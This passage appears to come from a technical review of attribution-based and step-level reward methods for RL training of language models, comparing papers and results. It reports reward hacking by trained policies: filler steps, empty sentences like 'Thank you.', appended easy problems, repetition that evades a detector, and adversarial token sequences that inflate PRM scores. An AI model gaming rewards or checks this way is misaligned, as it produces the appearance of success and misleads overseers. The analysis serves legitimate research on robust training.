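where L_C is the ordinary classification loss, L_F is small when the attributions are misleading in the intended way, and λ sets the balance. One version of L_F moved credit to the edges of the image. Another removed credit from the pixels that originally had the most, and it succeeded on 96% to 99.9% of 10,000 new images when it targeted Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method. A third swapped the attributions for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture. The swap worked on about 95% of test images for one network and almost none for another. Accuracy typically fell by about two percentage points.

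Heo and colleagues also tested whether one altered network had started to rely on different pixels. They disturbed pixels in order of attributed importance and measured the effect on the network's predictions. The original attributions still identified the pixels that mattered, while the new ones did worse than a random order. The fine-tuning had therefore changed the attributions much more than it had changed how the network made its predictions.

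Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that a network can be changed to produce almost any target attribution while keeping its outputs on real data the same. They assume that real data lie on a d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional input space, where d is much smaller than D. Training determines the network's output on the surface but leaves its gradient in the other D − d directions free. For any target, there is therefore a second network that gives the same outputs on the surface and whose attributions, after rescaling, have a mean squared difference from the target of at most d/D.

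In their loan example, a bank's classifier discriminates by gender, with a weight of 0.9 on gender (1 for men and −1 for women) and 0.1 on income. The bank includes the applicant's taxes as an input and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant because taxes are always 40% of income. The table gives gradient × input for a man with an income of 1 on the bank's scale.

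| Feature | Value | Credit, original classifier | Credit, manipulated classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Taxes | 0.4 | 0 | −400 |
| **Sum** | | **1.0** | **1.0** |

Gender now looks negligible beside income and taxes, although every decision is the same. Both attributions are complete, so checking the sum would not reveal the manipulation.

Text gives a trainer even more freedom in principle. A language model receives only the embeddings of tokens in its vocabulary, so its outputs on real text don't mathematically constrain its gradients at those embeddings. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes using this freedom by adding the outputs of a small "facade" network to those of the original. The facade is trained to give every class the same output, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but to have large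 gradients in a chosen pattern. A small output can have a large gradient. For example, adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to a score changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by 10.

### Deliberate manipulation and drift

In all these experiments, someone set out to produce misleading attributions. Reinforcement learning usually has no such aim. Suppose a policy with parameters θ also computes its own reward, R_θ(y), for a response y. The gradient of its expected reward has two parts:

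∇E[R_θ(y)] = E[R_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)]

The first part makes highly rewarded text more likely. The second changes the network so that the same text gets a higher reward, much as Heo and colleagues' L_F directly changes the attributions for a given image. PPO and GRPO use only the first part, because they treat rewards and advantages as fixed numbers during an update.

As with *GRAIL*, the attributions for a given text can still drift as a side effect of training, because the same parameters also generate text. If the drift consistently gives more credit to some kinds of text, the policy can learn to write more of them.

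### Influence on the policy's own answer

A checker that returns only 1 or 0 for a mathematics answer has no useful gradient. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, use the policy's own answer probabilities instead. Their method, OAR, replaces token t of a finished solution with a padding token and measures how the policy's distribution over the final answer changes:

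Iₜ = KL(P ‖ P⁽ᵗ⁾)

P is the original distribution, P⁽ᵗ⁾ is the distribution after the replacement, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. This calculation takes one pass through the policy per token. A version that needs less compute adds a little noise to all the embeddings, measures the resulting change in the answer distribution, and uses gradient × input to split that change among the tokens.

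OAR then takes logarithms of the influences and rescales them within each response to run from 0 to 1. At the default settings, rescaled influences of 0.1, 0.7 and 1 become weights of 0.25, 2 and 3. Finally, OAR makes the weights average 1 and multiplies the response's advantage by them.

A token can strongly influence the policy's answer without affecting whether it is right, because replacing the token may only switch the policy from one wrong answer to another. Li, Kang and colleagues show that replacing a token with influence Iₜ changes the probability of a correct answer by at most √(Iₜ/2), so an influence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.1.

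The weights can also change as the policy becomes more confident. Early in training, replacing an important token might lower the probability of the policy's answer from 0.6 to 0.3. Later, the policy might be so sure of its answer that no single replacement changes the probability by more than 0.001. OAR would still rescale those influences to the full range from 0 to 1, so differences that are mostly noise could produce very unequal weights.

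The policy might also start stating its result just before the final answer. It could then copy the answer from that sentence, so replacing a token in the earlier algebra would affect the answer less. Credit would move from the algebra to that sentence, even if the algebra made the answer correct. The response's average advantage would stay the same, so the policy would gain no extra credit overall.

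Li, Kang and colleagues tested the influences on 500 solutions. For each token, they substituted the policy's second choice, let the policy finish the solution, and recorded whether a correct answer became wrong. Tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong were more common among OAR's top-ranked tokens than among those ranked highest by the policy's uncertainty. This supports the method, but the test is a single comparison and doesn't track how well OAR's ranking identifies these tokens as training proceeds.

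### Replaying a response with extra information

Some tasks reward a response on several checks. A database query, for example, may earn separate rewards for having the right format, running without an error and returning the right result. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRTPO, a method that uses the information behind each check to decide which tokens should get the credit. The policy processes its finished response again with all of this information in the prompt, such as the error message and a correct query, and then once more without the information for one reward. If the policy's prediction at a token changes, MRTPO treats that token as relevant to that reward.

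With qₜ as the distance between the two predictions at token t and q̄ as its average over the response, the weight on that reward's advantage is

wₜ = (1 − β) + β qₜ / q̄, with β = 0.5

A token with no relevance gets a weight of 0.5, and one with four times the average relevance gets 2.5. The weights average 1 for each reward. In one example, a query reads from a table called "telefone", which doesn't exist. Removing the error message changes the policy's prediction mostly at that word, so most of the extra penalty goes there.

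Zhai and colleagues checked the relevance scores on instructions where they knew which part of the response each checker reads. In responses from two of the models before this training, that part made up 10% and 12% of the tokens but had 28% and 33% of the total distance. They also trained a policy on database queries with the weights shuffled among the tokens of each response. Its average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 73.2% without shuffling and slightly below the 71.6% for equal weights. The positions of the weights therefore carried useful information over the training run as a whole, even though the network computing them kept changing.

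MRTPO has a version of OAR's scaling problem. Once a policy has learned a format, a reminder of the format barely changes its predictions, and dividing by q̄ magnifies the remaining differences. This often has no effect, because the weights matter only when some responses in a group earn a reward and others don't. In one task that required choosing and calling software tools, correctness varied within 61% of groups in the first ten steps, and this share later fell to about 10%.

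### Similarity to an expert's gradients

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's gradients to rank correct answers to the same question. Its method, Gradient-Aligned Reward (GAR), gives one reward per response, but drift can affect it in the same way.

GAR runs each correct solution through the current policy. At every position, it takes the numbers that enter the output layer, which turns them into next-token probabilities. It multiplies each number by the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that number. Averaging over positions and scaling to length 1 gives a vector v for the solution. The same calculation on an expert's solution from the training data gives vₐ, and the similarity is b = v · vₐ. Apart from a penalty for format errors, the reward for a correct response is

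1 + 0.5 max(0, b − b̄)

where b̄ is the average similarity among the group's correct responses. A wrong answer gets no bonus, so the policy cannot earn one by resembling the expert without solving the problem.

Suppose a group consists of three correct responses with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are 1.1, 1 and 1, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Similarities of 0.302, 0.300 and 0.298 would give rewards of 1.001, 1 and 1 but almost the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. So when every answer in a group is correct, even a tiny difference in similarity can determine which solutions training reinforces and which it suppresses.

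The average similarity among correct responses rose from 0.10 to 0.42 over 400 training steps. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as the policy's reasoning moving closer to the experts'. But the current policy computes both vectors, so the similarity could also rise if training made the vectors of all correct solutions more alike.

On six problems with several known solution methods, responses that used the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, and those that used another method averaged 0.13, so GAR can distinguish between methods. But the average at the start of training was 0.10, lower than even the figure for different methods. Unless the six problems are unusual, no mix of methods would give an average that low, so the similarity computed for the same two solutions may also have risen during training.

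Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average similarity cannot fall. They let the probability of each response change but hold its similarity fixed, so the proof does not cover this kind of drift. Scoring the same saved solutions with the first and last versions of the policy would distinguish between the two explanations.

### A reward model that developers retrain

Retraining a reward model on the policy's latest outputs, as one variant in *DeepSeekMath* does, can also change attributions. The problem in the loan example can then arise by accident. If a stock phrase appears in every good response in the latest batch and in no bad ones, the reward model can fit the labels as well by crediting the phrase as by crediting the reasoning.

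If the attribution network wrongly credits a phrase, the policy will use that phrase more often. The next round of labels can correct the error if the batch includes enough bad responses that contain the phrase. Retraining the network can therefore create or remove misplaced credit.

### Rewards read from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the original model to keep the reward from drifting. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or retract its own false claims. The main part of the reward came from probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations. The probes learned to predict Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels for good and bad corrections. During training, they read the frozen copy's activations as it processed the policy's text. The frozen copy also judged whether each correction was clear and on topic, which made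 it harder to get a high reward with unnatural text.

After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues had the probes read the trained policy's activations instead of the frozen copy's. The probes chose the best of 32 corrections about as well as they had with the frozen copy. This is fairly direct evidence that the relevant activations had drifted little, although it comes from one run and concerns probes rather than token attributions. The reward had never depended on the policy's own activations, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it did.

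They also looked for signs that the policy had gamed the reward. Without the separate corrections, the trained policy produced 10% fewer false claims than the original model. It averaged 63.4 claims per response, compared with 63.6 for the original, so making fewer claims does not explain the reduction. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained policy's response 50.9% of the time, so there was no sign of a general loss of quality. Scores on standard benchmarks were also similar.

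Gemini supplied the probes' training labels as well as the claim counts and the preferences. If it consistently mislabelled some false claims as true, the policy could learn to make such claims without the counts or preferences revealing it. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand, which reduces this risk. They conclude that the intended behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than evading the probes, but acknowledge that further training could change this.

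## What policies did when trained on step-level rewards

Most of the incentives above were derived from formulas, and few researchers have looked for them in training runs. There is more evidence from training on rewards for whole reasoning steps. In four studies of mathematical reasoning, researchers trained policies of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on scores from process reward models (PRMs) and saw the reward rise while accuracy fell or stayed near zero. Some of these failures came from the rule that combined the step scores, and others came from text that the PRM scored wrongly.

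### Sums reward extra steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a policy with PPO on the sum of its step scores plus a reward for a correct answer:

Σₖ rₖ + 5 [answer correct]

Here rₖ is the PRM's score for step k, between 0 and 1. A correct answer is worth 5, so six extra steps that score 0.9 each are worth more than getting the answer right.

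The policy began to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. One response started with "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97) and later reached "Step nothing" (0.13). Its return was 146.42, so it had more than 140 steps, since no step can earn more than 1. Scores are never negative, so even "Step nothing" raised the return. After one pass through the training data, the policy solved 11.2% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, down from 24.9% before training. A policy trained only on correct answers solved 30.6%.

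The way Gao and colleagues labelled the PRM's training data helps explain the high scores. They counted a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. A step with no content rarely ruins a solution, so it usually counts as correct.

Two common remedies did not reliably remove the incentive to pad solutions. In tests on artificially padded solutions, those with added nonsense steps still earned a higher return than the originals, even with a penalty for each step. The other remedy divides the total reward by the number of steps, but a policy can raise this average by repeating a step that scores above it. Solutions that repeated their last sentence enough times scored higher than the originals.

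Gao and colleagues propose two corrections. *Clip* replaces each score with min(rₖ − η, 0), where η is a threshold, so an extra step can't increase the total reward. *Delta* replaces the score for most steps with rₖ − rₖ₊₁, so later scores cancel and the return at step k is rₖ plus the reward for a correct answer, however many steps follow. GRM and ADOPS, the corrections that Forbes and colleagues adapted, address the same problem. With Clip and Delta together, accuracy on MATH was 31.4%, slightly above the 30.6% from rewarding only correct answers. On two 7-billion-parameter models trained for mathematics, the differences were +0.2 and −0.4 points. The corrections clearly prevented the collapse, but there is weaker evidence that step scores then improved accuracy.

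### The minimum instead of the sum

Summing can also go wrong when a PRM gives bad steps negative scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a response with three steps of preliminary thinking and six of solution. The paper's method, PURE, replaces the sum with the lowest score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its return, and later steps get 0.

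| Step | PRM score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summing the step scores reinforces the thinking and suppresses every step of the solution, including the two that scored well. Policies trained this way learned to think about the problem without solving it. With the minimum score, padding the solution doesn't increase the reward, because an extra step can't raise the lowest score. PURE smoothly approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T at 0.1, so the worst steps dominate.

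When the policy was trained on the sum of step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum step reward gave 49.3%, close to the 48.3% from training only on correct answers. Using the minimum and adding correct-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%, but nearly all of the lead over training only on correct answers came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the averages were about 46% and 45%.

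The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used only the PRM, the policy eventually found another exploit, at step 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues describe. It wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave such a sentence a high score even though no solution followed. The minimum may also encourage short responses, since each further step can lower the reward but never raise it.

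Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this exploit. However, when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in another run, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had started to write long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and the collapse took only five updates. Giving no reward to responses that a detector flagged as repetitive barely helped, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

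### Appended problems, split steps and single steps

In *SPARK* (a framework later renamed ScalePRM), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found three more exploits. Their PRM is a language model that checks each step in writing, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict y of 1 or 0 on the whole solution. They trained a policy with GRPO and tried several formulas for turning these judgements into rewards.

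The simplest reward was y alone. The policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one response, it got a question about walking speed wrong, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received a reward of 1. This worked because the reward depended only on the PRM's verdict, which was based on the appended problem. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to nearly zero.

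Rahman and colleagues fixed this by multiplying y by a format check. The check is 1 if the response has exactly one answer field, one boxed result and no text after the answer, and 0 otherwise, so a response that appends a problem gets no reward. With the check, the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on reference answers.

A second formula added the share of steps marked correct, k out of n:

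0.4 k/n + 0.6 y

Suppose the PRM marks two of ten steps as wrong, so the first term is 0.32. If the policy splits the eight good steps into 38, the term rises to 0.38 with the same two errors. The gain is small, but when all the verdicts in a group agree, GRPO magnifies it, just as it magnifies GAR's bonuses. The policy solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, and reached the same answer both times. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the formulas compared.

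Step counts also grew under a third formula, *Selective Advantage*, which gives a token the response's advantage only if the mark on its step agrees with the advantage's sign. Steps marked correct in failed solutions therefore get 0 instead of a penalty. Suppose all eight answers in the earlier group, two of them correct, contain the same filler step. Under ordinary GRPO, the filler gains 2 × 1.73 and loses 6 × 0.58, which cancel. If the PRM marks the filler correct, Selective Advantage removes the losses and keeps the gains. Rahman and colleagues add that the PRM found few errors in very long solutions, so the marks filtered out less and less.

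The opposite exploit appeared with a formula from *RL Tango* (2025), which gives each of a solution's K steps a reward of 1/K or −1/K. The division was meant to remove bias towards a particular number of steps, but the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues say this happened because a single correct step earns 1, while each step of a longer solution earns only 1/K. That can't be the full explanation, because K rewards of 1/K also add up to 1.

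The rest of the incentive comes from the next part of the formula, which subtracts the group's average step reward from each step's reward. Suppose a group has two solutions, one with a single step and one with four, and the PRM marks every step correct. The single step gets a reward of 1 and the other four get 0.25 each, so the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Solution | Sum of raw rewards | Reward per step after normalising | Step advantage at the start |
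|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Four steps | 1 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The longer solution has the average subtracted four times. Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse to one-step solutions when they subtracted an average at each step. They avoided it by subtracting a single baseline from each return. One-step solutions can also hide errors, because Rahman and colleagues' PRM usually marked the single step correct.

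Rahman and colleagues say that Selective Advantage and the *RL Tango* formula failed in these ways without "step penalties", but they give no formula for the penalties. In their comparison on three benchmarks, Selective Advantage reached 44.0% and the *RL Tango* formula reached 41.2%. Using only the verdict and the format check, with equal credit for every token, reached 41.1%.

### Errors in the process reward model

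A better formula can't help if the PRM gives high scores to bad text. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this on Skywork's PRMs, which estimate the chance of eventual success, and on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error. They used the last step's score as the reward for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen.

They first edited existing solutions and questions and measured the average change in reward.

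| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing a solution rightly had little effect on either model's score, but neither score fell much when the solution answered a different question. Rahman and colleagues' policy exploited the same weakness in another PRM by appending problems. In their main text, Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as penalizing mismatched questions much more than Qwen does, but these averages, from their appendix, suggest the reverse.

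Next, they used gradients to search for token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised each sequence on eight solutions to problems from AIME24, the 2024 edition of a difficult US school competition, and tested it on eight from AIME25. The table shows the results for sequences of 100 tokens.

| PRM | AIME24 before | AIME24 after | AIME25 before | AIME25 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
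| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The sequence for the small Skywork model worked almost as well on new problems. Such sequences consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The attack had little effect on the larger Skywork model and failed on Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to its use of the minimum step score, since raising one step's score tends to lower another's. But the search on Qwen ended with a lower reward than adding no tokens, so the failure may reflect a poor search.

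Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on AIME24 problems, using only PRM scores as the reward, and the policy found an exploit for the Qwen PRM. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so the lowest score stayed high. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy, so low accuracy alone is weak evidence about the PRM. The large rise in reward without a similar rise in accuracy is stronger evidence.

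Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME25 problems to find out what had raised the Skywork reward. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. They attribute the 0.169 drop, which is 43% of the gain over the untrained policy, to style. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily due to better reasoning, because rephrasing can also leave a flawed but elaborate argument intact. Rephrasing had barely changed the larger Skywork model's scores on ordinary solutions, so a PRM's stability on existing text may not predict how it will score text from a policy trained against it.

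### What carries over to attribution-based rewards

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes hacking caused by how rewards pass between steps from hacking caused by biases such as length. The distinction is useful here because attribution methods can change how a score is divided without correcting the score itself.

P2T inherits a PRM's errors directly. If the PRM gives an empty opening sentence a score of 1, each of its tokens gets at least 1 added to its advantage. Because P2T doesn't sum rewards over later steps, it avoids the incentive that led Gao and colleagues' policy to write over 140 steps. But at any given point, an easy step that scores 0.97 still gets a higher reward than a necessary but difficult step that scores 0.6, and the policy can face the same choice after each easy step. The ordinary GRPO advantage discourages putting off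 the difficult step if doing so leads to wrong answers, but it is zero when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, which leaves only the PRM's scores to guide training.

Methods that divide a fixed total, such as ABC and SCAR, give a response no more reward for extra steps that leave its score unchanged, although the extra text can still take credit from earlier text. But the total still reflects the reward model's errors. Suppose a string of connectives raises a flawed solution's score by 0.62, as it did with the small Skywork model. The total rises by the same amount, and an accurate attribution gives much of the increase to the connectives. Sequence-level training would spread the increase over the whole response and would need more samples to single out the connectives. A more accurate attribution could therefore help a policy learn this exploit faster, though none of the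 four studies tested that.

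## Attribution-based and sequence-level rewards compared in training

Sequence-level training, the usual baseline, already produces reward hacking. Rahman and colleagues' policy, which learned to append an easy problem to its answer, received one verdict per response. Koo and colleagues found a milder case in dialogue when they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a single reward at the end of each response. The reward model's average score rose from 5.40 to 5.94, which under the usual formula implies that people would prefer the trained policy to the starting one about 63% of the time. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the two on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the trained policy won only 48.7% of comparisons. It won about 56% on the helpfulness part of the benchmark, which is closest to its training data. Koo and colleagues suspect that the policy had overfitted to the reward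 model. Attribution-based rewards should therefore be judged by whether they lead to more or less hacking than sequence-level rewards do.

### Splitting evenly and splitting by attribution

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with a control that spreads the score evenly over the tokens. The table gives the average reward over all of training.

| Task | Policy | Single reward at the end | Even split | ABC |
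|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA (7 billion) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, ABC gained 0.77 over the single reward, but splitting the reward evenly across tokens gained 0.66 without using any attribution. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the reward earlier rather than from choosing which tokens to reward. On summaries, the differences were within the margins of error. Attention made a clear difference only on film reviews.

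A method that learns faster also has a higher average reward over training, even if a slower method ends at the same reward. When Chan and colleagues lengthened the film reviews to as many as 160 tokens, the baseline, which trains with a single reward, often reached a good policy and then lost it, while the even split and ABC stayed stable. They did not search widely for settings that might have made the baseline stable.

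On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic judge separate from the reward model preferred the ABC dialogue policy to the one trained on a single reward 69.3% of the time, a large difference in quality. Chan and colleagues did not report the same comparison for a policy trained with the reward split evenly across tokens, so the improvement may not be due to attention.

Cao and colleagues reused Chan and colleagues' code for film reviews and dialogue, but measured reward on test prompts after training.

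| Task | Single reward at the end | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the even split beat the single reward on film reviews and lost to it in dialogue. Chan and colleagues found the reverse on both tasks, so the effect of an even split evidently depends on the set-up or on when one measures it. Cao and colleagues also report a spread of 0.00 for some averages over five runs. Separate reinforcement learning runs rarely agree that closely, so those figures may understate the uncertainty.

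The attribution method had the highest reward on every task in both studies. Attributions therefore seem to help a policy raise the reward model's score.

### Reward that preference doesn't match

Reward and preference diverged widely for SCAR's summaries, whose average reward was 2.75 points above the baseline's. Under the usual formula for converting reward gaps to win rates, that gap predicts a 94% win rate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries in only 61.2% of comparisons. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.46 points, a sixth of the measured one. The two measures roughly agreed in dialogue, where SCAR's lead of 0.38 points predicts a 59% win rate and GPT-4 Turbo preferred its responses 56.3% of the time.

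Variation between posts could explain part of the discrepancy on summaries, because if the score gap varies a lot, the average win rate will be lower than the average gap suggests. But if the gaps are normally distributed, their standard deviation would have to be about ten points to bring the win rate down from 94% to 61%, which seems unlikely when the average scores are 1.60 and 4.35. The reward model may also exaggerate differences. Its rankings matched human choices on only about 74% of validation pairs, and Gemini's criteria may differ from those of the people who labelled the data.

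Over-optimisation would produce the same pattern. Cao and colleagues left more room for it on summaries, where they used a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model than on the other two tasks (0.05 against 0.2). But the result can't show that Shapley credit caused any hacking. SCAR raised the score much further than the baseline did, and over-optimisation tends to grow with the amount of optimisation, whatever the credit method. A sequence-level policy trained until it also scored 4.35 might have won more or fewer comparisons than SCAR.

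Koo and colleagues argue that explanation-based rewards avoid overfitting to the reward model. The table shows some of their results. Win rates are against the starting model and corrected for length. GPT-4 Turbo also graded MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. "Searched" means that Bayesian optimisation chose the weights.

| Reward | HH-RLHF: reward | HH-RLHF: win rate | UltraFeedback: reward | UltraFeedback: win rate | UltraFeedback: MT-Bench |
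|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% | 7.17 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% | 7.28 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 53.95% | 4.46 | 53.8% | 7.81 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.36% | 4.46 | 59.2% | 7.28 |
| SHAP and LIME, searched | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% | 7.61 |
| SHAP and attention, searched | 6.47 | 56.9% | 4.48 | 51.1% | 7.71 |

The results on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful dialogue, support their argument. SHAP and LIME had slightly lower rewards than the baseline but win rates more than five points higher. On UltraFeedback, a broader set of instructions, SHAP had a higher reward than the baseline but a lower win rate. The searched mix of SHAP and attention had the second-highest reward in the table and the lowest win rate.

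These two policies score below the baseline on one benchmark, which could suggest over-optimisation, but they have the highest scores on the other (last column), even though both benchmarks use the same judge. Unlike the baseline, each searched version also had the advantage of continuing training from the best of its 25 trial runs.

### Accuracy and outside graders

Performance in mathematics can be measured without relying on a reward model's scores. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured the share of problems it solved across seven benchmarks.

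| Training signal | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% |
| Correct answers | 48.0% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 50.6% |
| Correct answers and step scores split by P2T | 53.8% |

P2T scored 53.8%, against 48.0% for training on correct answers alone, but this gap reflects two changes, because only P2T's policy had access to a process reward model. The step scores account for 2.6 points of the gain and the split within steps for the other 3.2. P2T also beat training on correct answers alone for three other text models and one that reads images, and did no worse on any benchmark, but those comparisons don't separate the effect of the step scores from that of the split.

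When Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for the step scores, the policy solved 52.4% of the problems. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on scores from that PRM alone, and it learned to hack the reward by writing one empty sentence, solving no problems. The policies and training problems differed, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that Wu and colleagues kept the reward for correct answers. Their result is good evidence that splitting step scores need not cause a collapse when a reliable check supplies part of the signal. It is weaker evidence about tasks that have no such check.

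Zhang and colleagues tested *Grad2Reward* on medical and scientific questions without a single right answer. Two models larger than the training judge, from the Qwen and Mistral families, graded the results. *Grad2Reward* scored 0.4 to 5.4 points higher than ordinary GRPO in all 24 comparisons, which covered three policies, four datasets and two graders. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the smallest policy scored 44.5 with *Grad2Reward* and 39.5 with GRPO under the Qwen grader, and 36.4 and 32.4 under the Mistral grader.

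Larger models rated the policy highly, which suggests that it had not mainly learned to fool its own small judge. Replacing the small judge with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9. However, the graders worked from rubrics, so they could miss text that satisfies a rubric without helping the reader.

*Grad2Reward* also changes how GRPO calculates advantages, in a way that favours early tokens even when credit is spread evenly. Comparing it with two versions that use only the size of each token's gradient holds this change constant. Those versions scored 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both versions also beat GRPO, but the GRPO row in their ablation table contains the untrained model's scores. Compared with GRPO's scores in the main results, both versions score higher on two datasets and lower on two. Identifying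 the tokens the judge was sensitive to therefore brought no consistent benefit, and the gain depended on also identifying the direction in which those tokens pushed the verdict.

### DATC against GRPO from the same start

Hu and colleagues ran the closest comparison between token weights (DATC) and a uniform advantage (GRPO). Within each setting, both methods used the same reward model, starting policy and number of samples. Both also penalized responses over 1,024 tokens and gave the lowest reward to responses with 32 or more line breaks in a row, which blocked two easy exploits.

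The table gives the reward model's score and the AlpacaEval win rate before training, after GRPO and after DATC. The last two columns show the gain in win rate divided by the gain in reward, first for GRPO over the starting policy and then for DATC over GRPO.

| Policy | Reward: start, GRPO, DATC | Win rate: start, GRPO, DATC | Win-rate points per point of reward: GRPO | DATC's extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
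| Qwen3-14B, base | 3.75, 10.87, 13.35 | 7.0%, 37.4%, 49.6% | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 11.43, 13.75, 14.43 | 63.4%, 72.8%, 73.7% | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −8.08, 4.55, 11.80 | 4.0%, 9.7%, 12.6% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.26, 19.61, 24.73 | 11.5%, 21.6%, 27.1% | 0.51 | 1.07 |

If DATC had earned its extra reward mainly by exploiting the reward model, each unit of that reward should have come with a much smaller gain in win rate than each unit of GRPO's. The gain was larger in two settings and only slightly smaller in a third. The exception is the instruction-tuned Qwen model, where DATC's lead of 0.9 points is smaller than the 1.6-point standard deviation between its runs. These ratios are rough, because the reward and the win rate come from different prompts and the judge, GPT-4.1, may share some of the reward model's preferences.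 But they give no sign that DATC made over-optimisation worse over 250 updates.

Human evaluators agreed with the automatic judge. Hu and colleagues had seven people each choose the best of four anonymous responses to each of 120 prompts, then counted which method won each prompt. DATC won 78 prompts, GRPO 20, P2T 18 and RED 4. All four policies came from the base Qwen model, and the next table shows that model's results with other ways of weighting tokens.

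| Training method | Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 3.75 | 7.0% | 6.53 |
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 7.70 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 7.99 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each response | 10.73 | 32.6% | 7.51 |
| DATC, gradient sizes only | −4.02 | 1.5% | 2.71 |
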